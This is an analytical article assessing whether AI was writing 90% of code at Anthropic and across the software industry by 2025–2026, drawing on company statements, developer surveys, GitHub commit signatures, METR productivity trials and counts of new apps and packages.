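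The chart suggests that the range of 70% to 90% was about right or slightly low when the spokesperson gave it in January 2026, but too high, at least for merged code, when Amodei gave it in September 2025. For AI's share to reach even 70% in the third quarter of 2025, engineers would have had to type only a little over half as much as in 2024.

### Figures from later in 2026

Anthropic has not published a clearer number for the share since June. The company said in its August 2026 Risk Report that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). That could mean anything from about 75% upwards, and it is vaguer than what the company said in June.

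In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document that a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Companies have strong legal reasons to be careful in such a filing. Ducellier (2026) covered it for the French technology site LeMagIT in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* ("90% of Claude's code is now written by Claude"). If the 90% refers to all of Anthropic's merged code, the company reached that level at some unspecified point before late October 2026, possibly more than a year after the deadline. But "Claude's code" could also mean the code of one product, and Anthropic had already given a figure of about 90% for Claude Code in January.

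Another 90% figure from that autumn is easy to confuse with these. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported in September that AI had collaborated with people on more than 90% of Anthropic's research work as of August, and that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from 1% in March. Both figures are shares of work rather than code. An AI can collaborate on a project whether it writes a tenth of the lines or all of them, so the 90% figure is little evidence of how much code AI wrote.

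### September 2025, February 2026 and March 2026

The forecast failed at Anthropic if only merged code counts. AI's share was well short of 90% by 10 September 2025, and no plausible error in Greenblatt's estimate or in the chart is large enough to explain the difference. The result is less clear for all useful code. Greenblatt's rough estimate and Amodei's range from the same month both start at 70%, and whether the true share reached 90% depends on how many scripts Claude was writing for each merged line. The chance that it did seems to be about one in four. Greenblatt acknowledged that the forecast might have come true on a very broad count.

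The odds that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's merged code in February 2026 are close to even. For AI's share to be that high, engineers had to be typing 42% less code than in 2024, which is easy to believable given that some had stopped typing it altogether. Greenblatt had guessed that AI would reach 90% between December 2025 and June 2026, and that looks about right. But 90% was only the top of the spokesperson's range in January, and in May the company said only "more than 80%". So by Anthropic's own count, the share had probably not reached 90% when Amodei spoke to Patel. It may well have if we add the lines by Claude that the company couldn't trace and leave out auto-generated code, and it very likely had if we include scripts and experiments. His "it happened at Anthropic" was therefore a fair description of all the company's code.

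The second part of the prediction, that AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" by 10 March 2026, had not come true for merged code. If "essentially all" means at least 95%, engineers would have had to type less than a third of what they typed in 2024. Two months later, the company's own figure was still only "more than 80%". In June, Anthropic was still writing that humans "will stop writing code entirely" once Claude's code was as good as theirs, and it thought the two were roughly equal by then. For all code, the leaders' figure of "90% or more" is consistent with 95%, but no measurement confirms it. By March, AI was writing essentially all of the code produced by Cherny and some of his colleagues.

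## How much code was AI writing elsewhere?

Across the software industry, AI was writing far less than 90% of the code in September 2025. Developers surveyed that autumn put its share of their merged code at 22%, and Google, which had an incentive to publish a high number, reported 50%. The surveyed share rose to about 27% by early 2026 and passed half by the middle of the year. If Amodei meant all professional code, his predictions were far too high for both of his dates.

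The one serious counterargument is that AI was adding so much extra code that people's share of the total had become small. This can't be ruled out for code that nobody keeps, but no measurement supports it.

### What companies announced

Google's figures are the easiest to follow because the company has reported the same kind of figure several times. AI generated 25% of its new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google's finance chief still put the share at about 50% on 4 February 2026, according to Tech4Gamers' *CEO Of Google Announces That AI Now Generates 75% Of Its New Code* (2026). Either the share rose by half in under three months or the February figure was out of date.

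Google counts new code that its engineers have approved, which is close to merged code. Its figure is more likely to be too high than too low, because Google sells AI models for coding and its count of AI-written code could include lines that engineers reworked after AI drafted them.

Other companies' numbers are harder to interpret. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Meta was aiming for "similar levels" by the middle of 2026. *Google CEO Says 75% of New Code Is AI-Generated* gives the target, which was for 65% of Meta's engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If Meta only just met it, the other engineers used no AI, and everyone committed the same amount of code, AI's share would be 65% of 75%, or about 49%. The same article reports that AI was generating 65% of new code at Snap, the company behind Snapchat.

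Microsoft's chief executive said AI wrote about 30% of the company's code, and Salesforce gave a similar number. In January 2026, Nolan compared these figures with Anthropic's 70% to 90%, but the Microsoft figure dates from April 2025, a month after Amodei's prediction, which is too early to test either deadline. Nolan's only evidence for OpenAI was a researcher who posts under the name Roon and said that AI wrote 100% of his code. Like Cherny's similar claim at Anthropic, this covers only one enthusiast's work.

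A company where AI writes 15% of the code has little reason to announce it, so announced figures will tend to be higher than those of companies in general. Even so, none of these companies claimed 90%.

### What developers reported

The best industry-wide figures near the two deadlines come from DX, a company that sells software for measuring how engineering teams perform. Every quarter it asks developers what share of their merged code AI wrote, counting only code merged without major human rewrites. *AI-assisted engineering Q4 impact report 2025* (2025) put the share at 22% across 266 companies for the last quarter of 2025, which began three weeks after Amodei's first deadline. *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) put it at 27.4% across more than 500 organisations for the first quarter of 2026.

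Far more developers used AI than these shares might suggest. ShiftMag's *This CTO Says 93% of Developers Use AI* reports DX data from the three months to 1 February 2026, in which 92.6% of developers used an AI coding assistant at least monthly and about 75% did so weekly. These percentages count developers, though people sometimes quote them as if they measured code. A developer who asks AI one question a month is included in the 92.6% and may still type nearly every line. Even developers who used AI every day put its share of their merged code at 24% in late 2025 and 31% in early 2026.

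These are estimates from memory. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) warns that developers may undercount what agents do on their own, or overcount if they think their employer rewards AI use. It treats the answers as estimates of how much coding work developers hand to AI, not how many lines of code AI produces. DX's customers have chosen to pay for measurement, so they may be ahead of the average company in using AI.

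The average of developers' answers can also differ from AI's share of the code. Suppose one developer merges 100 lines, 10% of them written by AI, and another merges 900 lines, 90% of them written by AI. Their average answer is 50%, but AI wrote 820 of the 1,000 lines, or 82%. If heavy users of AI merge much more code than their colleagues, the real share at DX's companies was higher than 22%. But it could have been 90% only if a small group of developers produced nearly all of the code.

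The survey figure then jumped to 52.7% for April to June 2026, according to DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026). The report also gives 24% and 34% for the two previous quarters, instead of the 22% and 27.4% that DX had published at the time. A seven-point difference between two figures for the same quarter shows how rough these numbers are, but neither figure is close to 90%.

### What a classifier found in public code

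Researchers can also try to tell from the code itself who wrote it. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) estimated that AI wrote 29% of the functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) in Python code that American developers contributed to public projects on GitHub. The share was 23–24% in France and Germany, 20% in India, and lower in China and Russia.

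The team trained a classifier to tell AI-written functions from human-written ones, using examples whose authorship they knew. The human examples came mostly from 2018, before AI could write usable code. For matching AI examples, one language model described each human function in English and a second wrote a new function from the description. The classifier scored 0.96 on a standard test, meaning that, given one AI function and one human function, it rates the AI one as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time. The team then ran it on 5 million functions from 2019 to 2024.

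This method can detect code that someone pasted from a chatbot or accepted from autocomplete, even though it has no AI signature. It can also mistake a tidy human-written function for AI code, or miss an AI draft that a person has reworked, so the estimate could be too high or too low. It covers only open-source projects in one language. Daniotti and colleagues note that their estimate is close to the shares reported at Microsoft and Amazon, which suggests that it isn't far off for companies.

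The more serious problem is that the data stop at the end of 2024. The paper came out on 22 January 2026 with "currently" in its abstract, and Nolan wrote a week later that 29% of American functions "are now AI-written". But 29% is an estimate for about ten weeks before Amodei made his prediction, so it can't show whether he was right. It does imply that he was forecasting roughly a tripling in six months outside Anthropic.

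### What coding agents signed

Several people have searched GitHub for the signatures that coding agents leave on commits, which are saved batches of changes to a codebase. Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) reports the developer Paul Kinlan's finding that Claude Code signed 0.7% of public commits in the week of 29 September 2025 and 4.5% in the week of 16 March 2026, by which time all AI coding tools together signed about 5%. *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) put Claude Code's share at 4% in early February.

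*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) looked for AI signatures in 5,682 codebases that much other software depends on, and found similar levels. Such counts depend heavily on which projects are included. The analyst firm RedMonk had examined fifteen large projects, most of them old and written in C, and found AI signatures on under 1% of commits in the first half of 2026. The paper's wider scan found 4.13% for the same months.

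All of these figures are minimums, probably far below the real share, because they miss unsigned AI code. Of 353 critical codebases that contained instruction files for coding agents, 125 had no signed commit all year. *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), by Amplifying, a company that tracks these tools, finds that Claude Code accounts for 83% of visible agent output, partly because agents that run inside a code editor often leave no trace. Robbes and colleagues also found that commits made with an agent's help are larger than other commits, so a 5% share of commits would be more than 5% of lines.

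Mistakes in the other direction are rare. When Robbes and colleagues checked about 400 flagged commits by hand, only eight were clear errors.

The share of projects with any sign of a coding agent is much higher, but it measures adoption, like the number of developers who use AI, because a project counts if it has one signed commit or one instruction file. The same team's *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) puts the share at 15–19% of GitHub projects in mid-October 2025, and at 22–29% of the established projects in their sample by 21 February 2026. Just after the first deadline, more than four fifths of projects therefore showed no sign of an agent. Some of them were certainly using one without leaving a trace, but nearly all of them would have had to be doing so for AI to have written 90% of public code.

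Agents' signatures have become much more common since. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found them on 32.5% of a sample of public pull requests up to 27 September 2026. The share of commits that carry them seems to have grown more slowly. O'Laughlin and colleagues forecast that Claude Code would account for more than 20% of daily public commits by the end of 2026. LangPop's *The AI coding tool index* (2026) estimates that there were about 4.1 million Claude-signed commits a week around the end of July. That would be 7% of the weekly total Kinlan counted in March, or less if the total has grown.

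| What is counted | Around September 2025 | February–March 2026 | Latest | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New code at Google (The Decoder, Tech4Gamers) | 50% | About 50% on 4 February | 75%, April 2026 | Too high |
| Merged code, as developers estimate it (DX) | 22–24% | 27–34% | 52.7%, April–June 2026 | Either way |
| Public commits signed by Claude Code (Conffab) | 0.7% | 4.5% | No later count | Far too low |
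| Signed commits in critical codebases (*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages*) | 0.48% in August | Above 3%, then above 5% | 5.32%, July 2026 | Far too low |
| Signed public pull requests (Amplifying) | No count | No count | 32.5%, September 2026 | Too low |

### Could extra code have brought the share to 90%?

John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, had marked his calendar to laugh at Amodei's prediction when its one-year deadline arrived. On 13 March 2026 he decided that Amodei had been roughly right, though for a reason Amodei hadn't given. He wrote that it "may well be true" that AI had generated 90% of the lines of code written that day, and that the actual figure was probably higher.

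He thought people might be writing about as many lines as they had a year before, while AI added to the total by producing services, apps and libraries that nobody would otherwise have made. Suppose people wrote 100 lines last year and write 100 again this year, while AI writes 900 for software that would not otherwise have existed. AI then writes 900 of the 1,000 lines, or 90%, without replacing any that people would have written. If AI instead took over 90 of the original 100 lines, its share would also be 90%, but people would be writing only 10.

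You can't tell these two cases apart from the share alone, as Gruber rightly said. In his version, the share keeps rising however much code people write. AI's share is 91% when there is ten times as much AI code as human code, and 99% when there is a hundred times as much.

He gave no measurement in March, but he offered one in May, in Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026). GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, had written that there were 1 billion commits on the site in 2025 and that there were now 275 million a week, a pace of about 14 billion a year. If people were making as many commits as before and AI made all the rest, AI's share would be 13 out of 14, or 93%.

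Treating that as confirmation assumes what Gruber needed to show. Daigle's figures don't include who made the commits or how many lines they contained. Some of the growth must come from people new to programming, and some comes from how tools save their work. Amplifying notes that Replit's agent saves a checkpoint after every prompt, so a single afternoon's task could add dozens of commits.

The 14-fold figure is also hard to reconcile with Kinlan's counts. A billion commits a year is about 19 million a week, yet Kinlan found 27.7 million in one week of September 2025 in public projects alone. The two counts must measure different things, and part of Daigle's increase may come from comparing unlike numbers. Kinlan's total roughly doubled between September and March, to 57.8 million a week. If AI made none of the commits in September and all of the increase since, its share in March was 52%.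 Signed Claude Code commits account for only 8% of the increase, so even 52% assumes a great deal of unsigned AI work.

Gruber's guess that people were writing as much code as before has some support, though human output has not been steady. AI World (2026) found that human-authored contributions to critical open-source projects rose from about 300,000 to 400,000 within a few months, probably with some help from AI, then fell for two months in a row from March 2026.

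The closest to direct evidence for Amodei comes from new software. *Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the team's earlier GitHub study in April 2026 on projects started since the end of August 2025. It found signs of coding agents in 72% of the new projects, compared with 26% of older ones. Among projects that used agents, AI had helped with a median of about 30% of commits in the new ones and 10% in the older ones. In a quarter of the new ones, it had helped with about 75% or more. AI was clearly writing a lot of new software. But these figures are shares of commits rather than of code, the median is well below 90%, and many of the new projects were tools for AI coding, made by the people most likely to use it.

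At DX's companies in early 2026, AI wrote about 27 of every 100 merged lines and people wrote 73. For AI to have written 90% of all code, merged or not, as Gruber's argument requires, it would have had to write nine lines for each human one, or about 657. That means about 630 unmerged AI lines for every 100 merged lines, even if people wrote no throwaway code of their own. Some developers running several agents surely passed that ratio, but it seems high for an industry in which a quarter of developers didn't use AI in a typical week.

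The evidence is against Gruber for code that ends up in somebody's product. He could have been right by March 2026 if we count every line that AI generated, including abandoned drafts and apps that one person used once, but nobody has counted those lines.

### Was slow adoption to blame?

In February 2026, AI was writing close to 90% of Anthropic's merged code, but around 30% at the average company in DX's survey. Amodei attributes gaps like this to diffusion. Patel told him in the interview that diffusion is "cope", an excuse people make when a model can't do something.

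Patel thought companies would adopt AI faster than they hire people if it could really do the work. An AI can read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes. Its copies can share what they know, and a company that has vetted one copy can add a thousand more without risking a bad hire. Hiring people is slower and riskier, yet companies do it constantly and pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages.

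Amodei replied that AI was spreading faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". He said that legal and security reviews keep large companies months behind start-ups, and that purchasing and persuading people also take time. A company's leaders, who may be far from the AI world, have to decide that Claude Code is worth $50 million, then explain it to managers two levels down, who have to plan how to roll it out to 3,000 developers. He said some big customers were so keen that they were taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing.

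Anthropic's own staff faced almost none of these obstacles, so the company gives a rough idea of what AI could do without them. In September 2025, AI was still writing only between half and three quarters of Anthropic's code. If we take 60% for Anthropic and 22% for everyone else, the industry was 68 points short of 90% and Anthropic was 30 points short, so slow adoption can explain at most the 38-point difference. By February 2026 Anthropic was close to 90%, and nearly all of the industry's shortfall was a gap between Anthropic and other companies. Patel's explanation therefore accounts for a good part of the miss in September, and Amodei's fits February much better. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different methods, and a bank's forty-year-old payment system may be harder for AI than Anthropic's code.

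The obstacles Amodei listed don't fit the data very well, however. Legal review and purchasing determine whether developers can have a tool, and by early 2026 more than 90% of developers in DX's data were using one. Some were doing so without approval; DX's *AI-assisted engineering Q1 impact report* (2026) found AI-written code even from developers with no recorded use of an approved tool. A company might have approved autocomplete but not an agent that can run commands on its machines, which would support part of Amodei's account. But developers who used AI every day certainly had access to some tool, and AI was writing less than a third of their merged code.

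Start-ups don't seem to have been ahead either, at least among DX's customers. *AI-assisted engineering* (Reock, 2026) found in the first quarter of 2026 that adoption was higher at larger companies than at smaller ones, and that traditional enterprises were adopting AI at higher rates. By the second quarter, the median share of AI-written code was around 50% at companies of every size. This evidence is limited because very small start-ups are unlikely to buy software for measuring their engineers, so the data probably leaves most of them out. Start-ups may also have been ahead earlier, with large companies catching up by the spring.

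In April 2026, new projects on GitHub were nearly three times as likely as old ones to show signs of a coding agent. Most public projects there have no lawyers or purchasing department, so if those were the main obstacles, old and new projects should have taken up agents at about the same rate. Part of the reason for the gap may be that it was easier to use agents to start a project than to work within years of other people's decisions, which would support Patel. The evidence on project size is mixed. Robbes and colleagues found that, among older projects, larger ones were more likely to contain files for agents, but AI helped with a smaller share of their commits.

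The best evidence for diffusion is the delay between better models and wider use. DX had expected the share of AI-written code to rise sharply in early 2026, because the models released in November and December 2025 were so much better. It rose only about five points that quarter, and DX suggested that most teams had not yet changed how they worked. The next quarter, it passed 50%. Anthropic had released two more models in February, so better AI explains some of that jump, but we would also expect a lag of a few months if people needed time to trust the tools and reorganise their work around them. Training seems to help too. According to DX, the job site Indeed raised AI adoption among its engineers from 25% to 97% with a self-paced course, without ordering them to use the tools.

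This kind of delay also weakens Patel's comparison with hiring. A new employee takes over a job and learns how the company works, but when a company buys a coding agent, its existing developers have to do much of the learning. They must work out which tasks to hand over, write instructions for them, and get used to merging code they didn't write. Amodei was right that this takes time even when the AI is good enough, but most of the delay seems to have come after legal review.

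## How much faster did AI make programmers?

In early 2026 AI was probably making experienced programmers between 1.1 and 2 times as fast. The range is wide because controlled trials had become hard to run and people tend to overestimate the gain in surveys. A year earlier, around the time of Amodei's prediction, AI seems to have slowed some experienced programmers down. No trial or survey average is close to the tenfold gain that "90% of the code" might suggest.

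### Lines are not hours

AI can write 90% of the code without making programmers anywhere near ten times as fast, because writing code is only about 25–35% of the work of producing software, according to Dubach's personal blog. The rest is code review, requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation.

The simple version of Amdahl's law, 1/(1 − *p*), treats AI's part of the job as instant. The full version allows for the time people spend writing instructions, waiting and checking the result:

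speedup = 1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*)

Here *c* is the fraction of working time that AI affects, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If the job used to take an hour, the unaffected part still takes 1 − *c* hours, and the affected part shrinks from *c* hours to *c*/*s*.

Suppose AI affects a fifth of a programmer's time and makes that part four times as fast, so *c* is 0.2 and *s* is 4. The job now takes 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85 hours, and the speedup is 1/0.85, or about 1.18. That 18% gain is within the 15–20% Amodei gave Patel, though he introduced his figure with "maybe, I don't know" and didn't say where it came from.

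Amodei estimated that the speedup had been about 5% six months earlier. If *c* was also 0.2 then, AI was making the affected part of the work only 1.3 times as fast (*s* = 1.3). Even if that fifth of the work took no time, the overall speedup would be 1/0.8, or 1.25, so a larger speedup would require AI to take over more of the job.

This is why automating the last part of the job matters so much to Amodei. If AI does its share instantly, doing half of the job doubles the speed. Doing 90% makes the work 10 times faster, 95% makes it 20 times faster, and 97.5% makes it 40 times faster. At 100%, no part of the job has to wait for a person. Amodei described the gains as a snowball, "like it's 10%, 20%, 25%, 40%", that would keep growing as long as Anthropic removed whatever still stopped it from "closing the loop".

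Those percentages measure working time, though, not lines of code. The curve gets steep once AI also does most of the reviewing, debugging and planning, so the steep part corresponds more to the later steps of Amodei's scale than to AI going from writing 90% of code to writing 100%.

In Redwood Research's analysis, Greenblatt similarly guessed that engineers at Anthropic would be less than twice as fast with AI writing 90% of their code, partly because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. A reader objected that good engineers don't merge bad code, and that a speedup of less than four times would be surprising. But AI could make engineers four times as fast just by writing their code only if they had been spending at least three quarters of their time on it. Few engineers do, so Greenblatt's guess is the better one.

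The law also assumes that the rest of the job stays the same size, but it may grow. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that human code review had become a new bottleneck because its staff were producing so much more code. A programmer who saves an hour of typing but spends an extra hour checking code saves no time overall.

### A trial that found a slowdown

The best-known experiment on the subject found that AI slowed programmers down. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the experiment between February and June 2025, so it tested the tools programmers had when Amodei made his prediction. The results are in Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

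METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged about 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, with equal odds. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and were paid $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could also work without AI on those tasks if they didn't expect it to help.

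Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%.

Becker and colleagues defined each task before randomly deciding whether developers could use AI on it, so that extra code wouldn't count as extra work. When developers could use AI, they produced 47% more lines of code per hour they expected a task to take. Measuring output in lines would have shown a large productivity gain from the same work.

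Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but they also had to write prompts, wait for answers and review them. They accepted fewer than 44% of AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. They were also unusually hard to help because they already knew their projects well, and much of what they knew was not written down where AI could read it. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best.

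Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount.

The result applies to a narrow group, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from it. They say it is consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Because the study had only 16 developers, the true slowdown could also have been close to zero. More generally, skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool is saving them time, even after weeks of using it.

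Patel raised the trial with Amodei for that reason, but got the measure wrong. He said there was "a 20% downlift" in the developers' output and how much of it they had merged. The trial measured how long tasks took, not how much code the developers merged. Taking 19% longer over each task means finishing about 16% fewer tasks an hour. The mistake doesn't affect his point about perception, which was accurate. Telling listeners that the tools in the trial were up to a year old by then would have been more useful.

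Amodei replied that within Anthropic the gain was "really unambiguous". He said the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself, and that it could see the results every few months when it launched a model. Neither point rebuts the study, because pressure to be productive doesn't make people good at judging what they would have done without a tool, and new models also depend on more chips and staff. Amodei gave the figure of 15–20% only when Patel asked why the company with the best coding model hadn't pulled ahead of its rivals.

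### Developers who would not work without AI

METR had started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. It published the results on 24 February 2026, eleven days after the interview came out, and said they were unreliable.

The second trial had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI than without it, and the 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Those estimates are equivalent to working 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast. METR (2026) gives confidence intervals from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so either group could have gained nothing.

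The larger problem was that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off some others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20 hours by hand.

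Holding back those tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts eight of them to nine hours and the other two to one hour. AI saves 26% of the time across all ten, but if the developer keeps the last two out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

METR thinks its figures are probably a lower bound for these developers, and that AI was likely speeding them up more in early 2026 than in early 2025. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The new trial's estimate of an 18% boost covers ten developers, and METR itself doesn't trust it. Some people reported it as the trial's overall finding, but Bowley (2026) rejects that reading in *METR's developer productivity research*.

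*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how much the missing tasks and developers could affect the result. The overall speedup in METR's data is about 6%, but it ranges from 5% to 25% depending on the task and the developer. Giving more weight to the cases where AI helped most raises the estimate to 20%. That figure isn't a best guess, and it can't account for tasks unlike any that developers submitted. But it suggests that the true speedup was still modest if the missing work resembled the work AI sped up most in the trial.

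METR is redesigning the experiment. It is considering shorter and better-paid trials, trials where everyone gets the same fixed tasks, and trials where each developer uses AI for every task or for none. The last option would stop developers from picking their tasks, but it would probably deter even more of those who rely on AI.

The 19% slowdown in the first trial still describes early 2025, but the second trial makes it a poor guide to 2026. Amodei's critics could fairly cite it against the tools of March 2025. It was out of date by the time Patel cited it in February 2026.

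### What programmers say about their own speed

People who use AI report much larger gains. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, which was meant to exclude extra work they took on because AI made it easier.

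Anthropic said it expected the true gain to be "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought hard about the question and METR had shown that developers overestimate such gains. It called the eightfold rise since 2024 in merged lines of code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Even so, it found it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

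METR ran a more careful survey between February and April 2026, with 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separately how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work had become (value). The two can differ a lot. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

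The median respondent to METR's survey reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. Value is closer to what an employer pays for, but most surveys don't measure it.

Even the value figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more questions about value. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only one of the seven seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR suspected that this person's output had grown more in quantity than in value. The sample also probably leans towards enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part and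 half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

Developers in the first trial thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but it had made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If people were still overestimating by that much in early 2026, the threefold speedup in METR's survey would really be about twofold, and the fourfold gain at Anthropic about 2.7-fold. The error may not have stayed the same size, and AI may now save so much time on some tasks that nobody could fail to notice.

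Companies' experiences also differ widely, and an average would hide the many companies where AI was still lowering productivity. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) cites an August 2026 study by the consultancy McKinsey, in which 25% of organisations reported that productivity had at least doubled and 30% reported that it had fallen.

### How could both 15–20% and four times be right?

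Amodei's estimate and Anthropic's poll came from the same company within weeks of each other, but one gain is at least fifteen times as large as the other. Both can be roughly right because they measure different things.

Amodei used the phrase "total factor speed up", which resembles total factor productivity, a measure economists use to compare output with all the inputs, including machines and labour. He was explaining why no AI company had a lasting lead, so he probably meant how much faster a company like Anthropic could develop better models, but in the poll individual employees reported how much they themselves produced.

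When AI makes researchers four times as fast, their company speeds up by less, because training a model takes weeks on a limited supply of chips and researchers have to wait for experiments to finish before they know what to try next. If only a fifth of the time it takes to develop a model depends on how fast people work, a fourfold speedup in their work means the company develops models 1.18 times as fast. This is the earlier calculation, with *c* now a share of the company's schedule instead of a programmer's week. Nobody has published the real share at Anthropic.

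The poll also concerned a newer model, Mythos Preview, which the employees rated in March. Amodei's interview came out on 13 February, and he was describing what coding models contributed "right now". Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview before outsiders did, but it probably had little effect on the speedup he had in mind.

Amodei's low figure also suited his explanation of why Anthropic's rivals were keeping up, while the poll's high figure suited Anthropic's argument in June that AI was already speeding up AI development. Neither figure comes from a measurement, and neither is a good guide to how much faster AI makes an ordinary programmer. Amodei's is probably too low because it includes so much work that programmers don't do, and the poll's is probably too high because it relies on what enthusiastic users believe about themselves.

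### Where was the "renaissance of software"?

Patel reasoned that if programmers had become much faster, there should be a lot of new software. He told Amodei that he couldn't see any such "renaissance of software". Amodei replied that AI takes time to spread and pointed to Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, though revenue measures how much people paid for AI rather than what they made with it.

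In September 2025 the developer Mike Judge had already asked why, if AI was making so many people so productive, there was no flood of "shovelware", or low-quality software produced in bulk. Searls (2025) replied in *I've got your shovelware right here* that much of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just when the tools were becoming good.

When Patel asked, one kind of software was already surging. New iPhone apps were up 60% in December 2025 on a year earlier, after three flat years, according to The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike*, published in January 2026. But in March, Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026) reported in *So where are all the AI apps?* that they had found no obvious surge in new Python packages, which are bundles of code that programmers publish for others to reuse. The only large change was that popular packages about AI were getting more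 than twice as many updates as other popular packages. They thought this might be because the people building AI tools are better at using them, or because investors were paying for more work on AI.

A month later they added a correction. People had published more than 25,000 new Python packages in March, nearly twice as many as in March 2025. Other counts also rose. For example, *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports increases for Rust, another programming language, and MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) reports an increase in apps.

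| Measure | Growth on a year earlier | Period |
|---|---|---|
| New App Store apps (The Information) | 30%, to nearly 600,000 | 2025 |
| New App Store apps (The Information) | 84%, to 235,800 | January–March 2026 |
| New App Store apps (MacStories) | 60% | January–March 2026 |
| New Python packages (Gallagher and Dimmendaal) | Nearly 100%, to over 25,000 | March 2026 |
| New Rust packages (Malo and colleagues) | 123% a year on average, up from 19% | Since February 2025 |
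| Code uploads to public GitHub projects (Malo and colleagues) | 80%, up from a usual 15% | January–March 2026 |

There was a boom in new software in 2026, and at least in Apple's App Store, it had begun shortly before Patel interviewed Amodei.

But more apps don't necessarily mean faster programmers, because the number of new apps depends at least as much on who wants to make one as on how quickly they can. TechSpot (2026) reports that people with little or no coding experience were driving the surge, and that the App Store was on course for more than a million new apps in 2026, against a previous record of 890,000 in 2016. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) puts the 2016 figure at over a million, falling to 474,000 two years later. Developers made the 2016 apps without AI, then made fewer because the store had become crowded.

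Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, is the most thorough study of the gap between code and finished software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. They estimate that developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone changed 17.3 times as many lines of code as before. But these developers made only 2.8 times as many commits, opened 2.5 times as many pull requests, worked on 1.5 times as many projects and put out 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that people can install.

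Most of the gain in coding is lost before it reaches the finished product, as Amdahl's law predicts, because people still have to review the code, fit it together and decide whether it is ready. Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI's output and human effort are poor substitutes, so even an unlimited supply of code would produce only a limited amount of extra software.

Their figures don't measure speed alone, because people may take up a new tool just as they start working harder. To check, the team ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect, and the other raised commits by about 23%, far less than the AI tools did. The figure for releases is less certain, because it is small enough that a burst of enthusiasm could explain much of it.

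Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in three of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to find even a small audience. The apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, but we can't tell which from the data.

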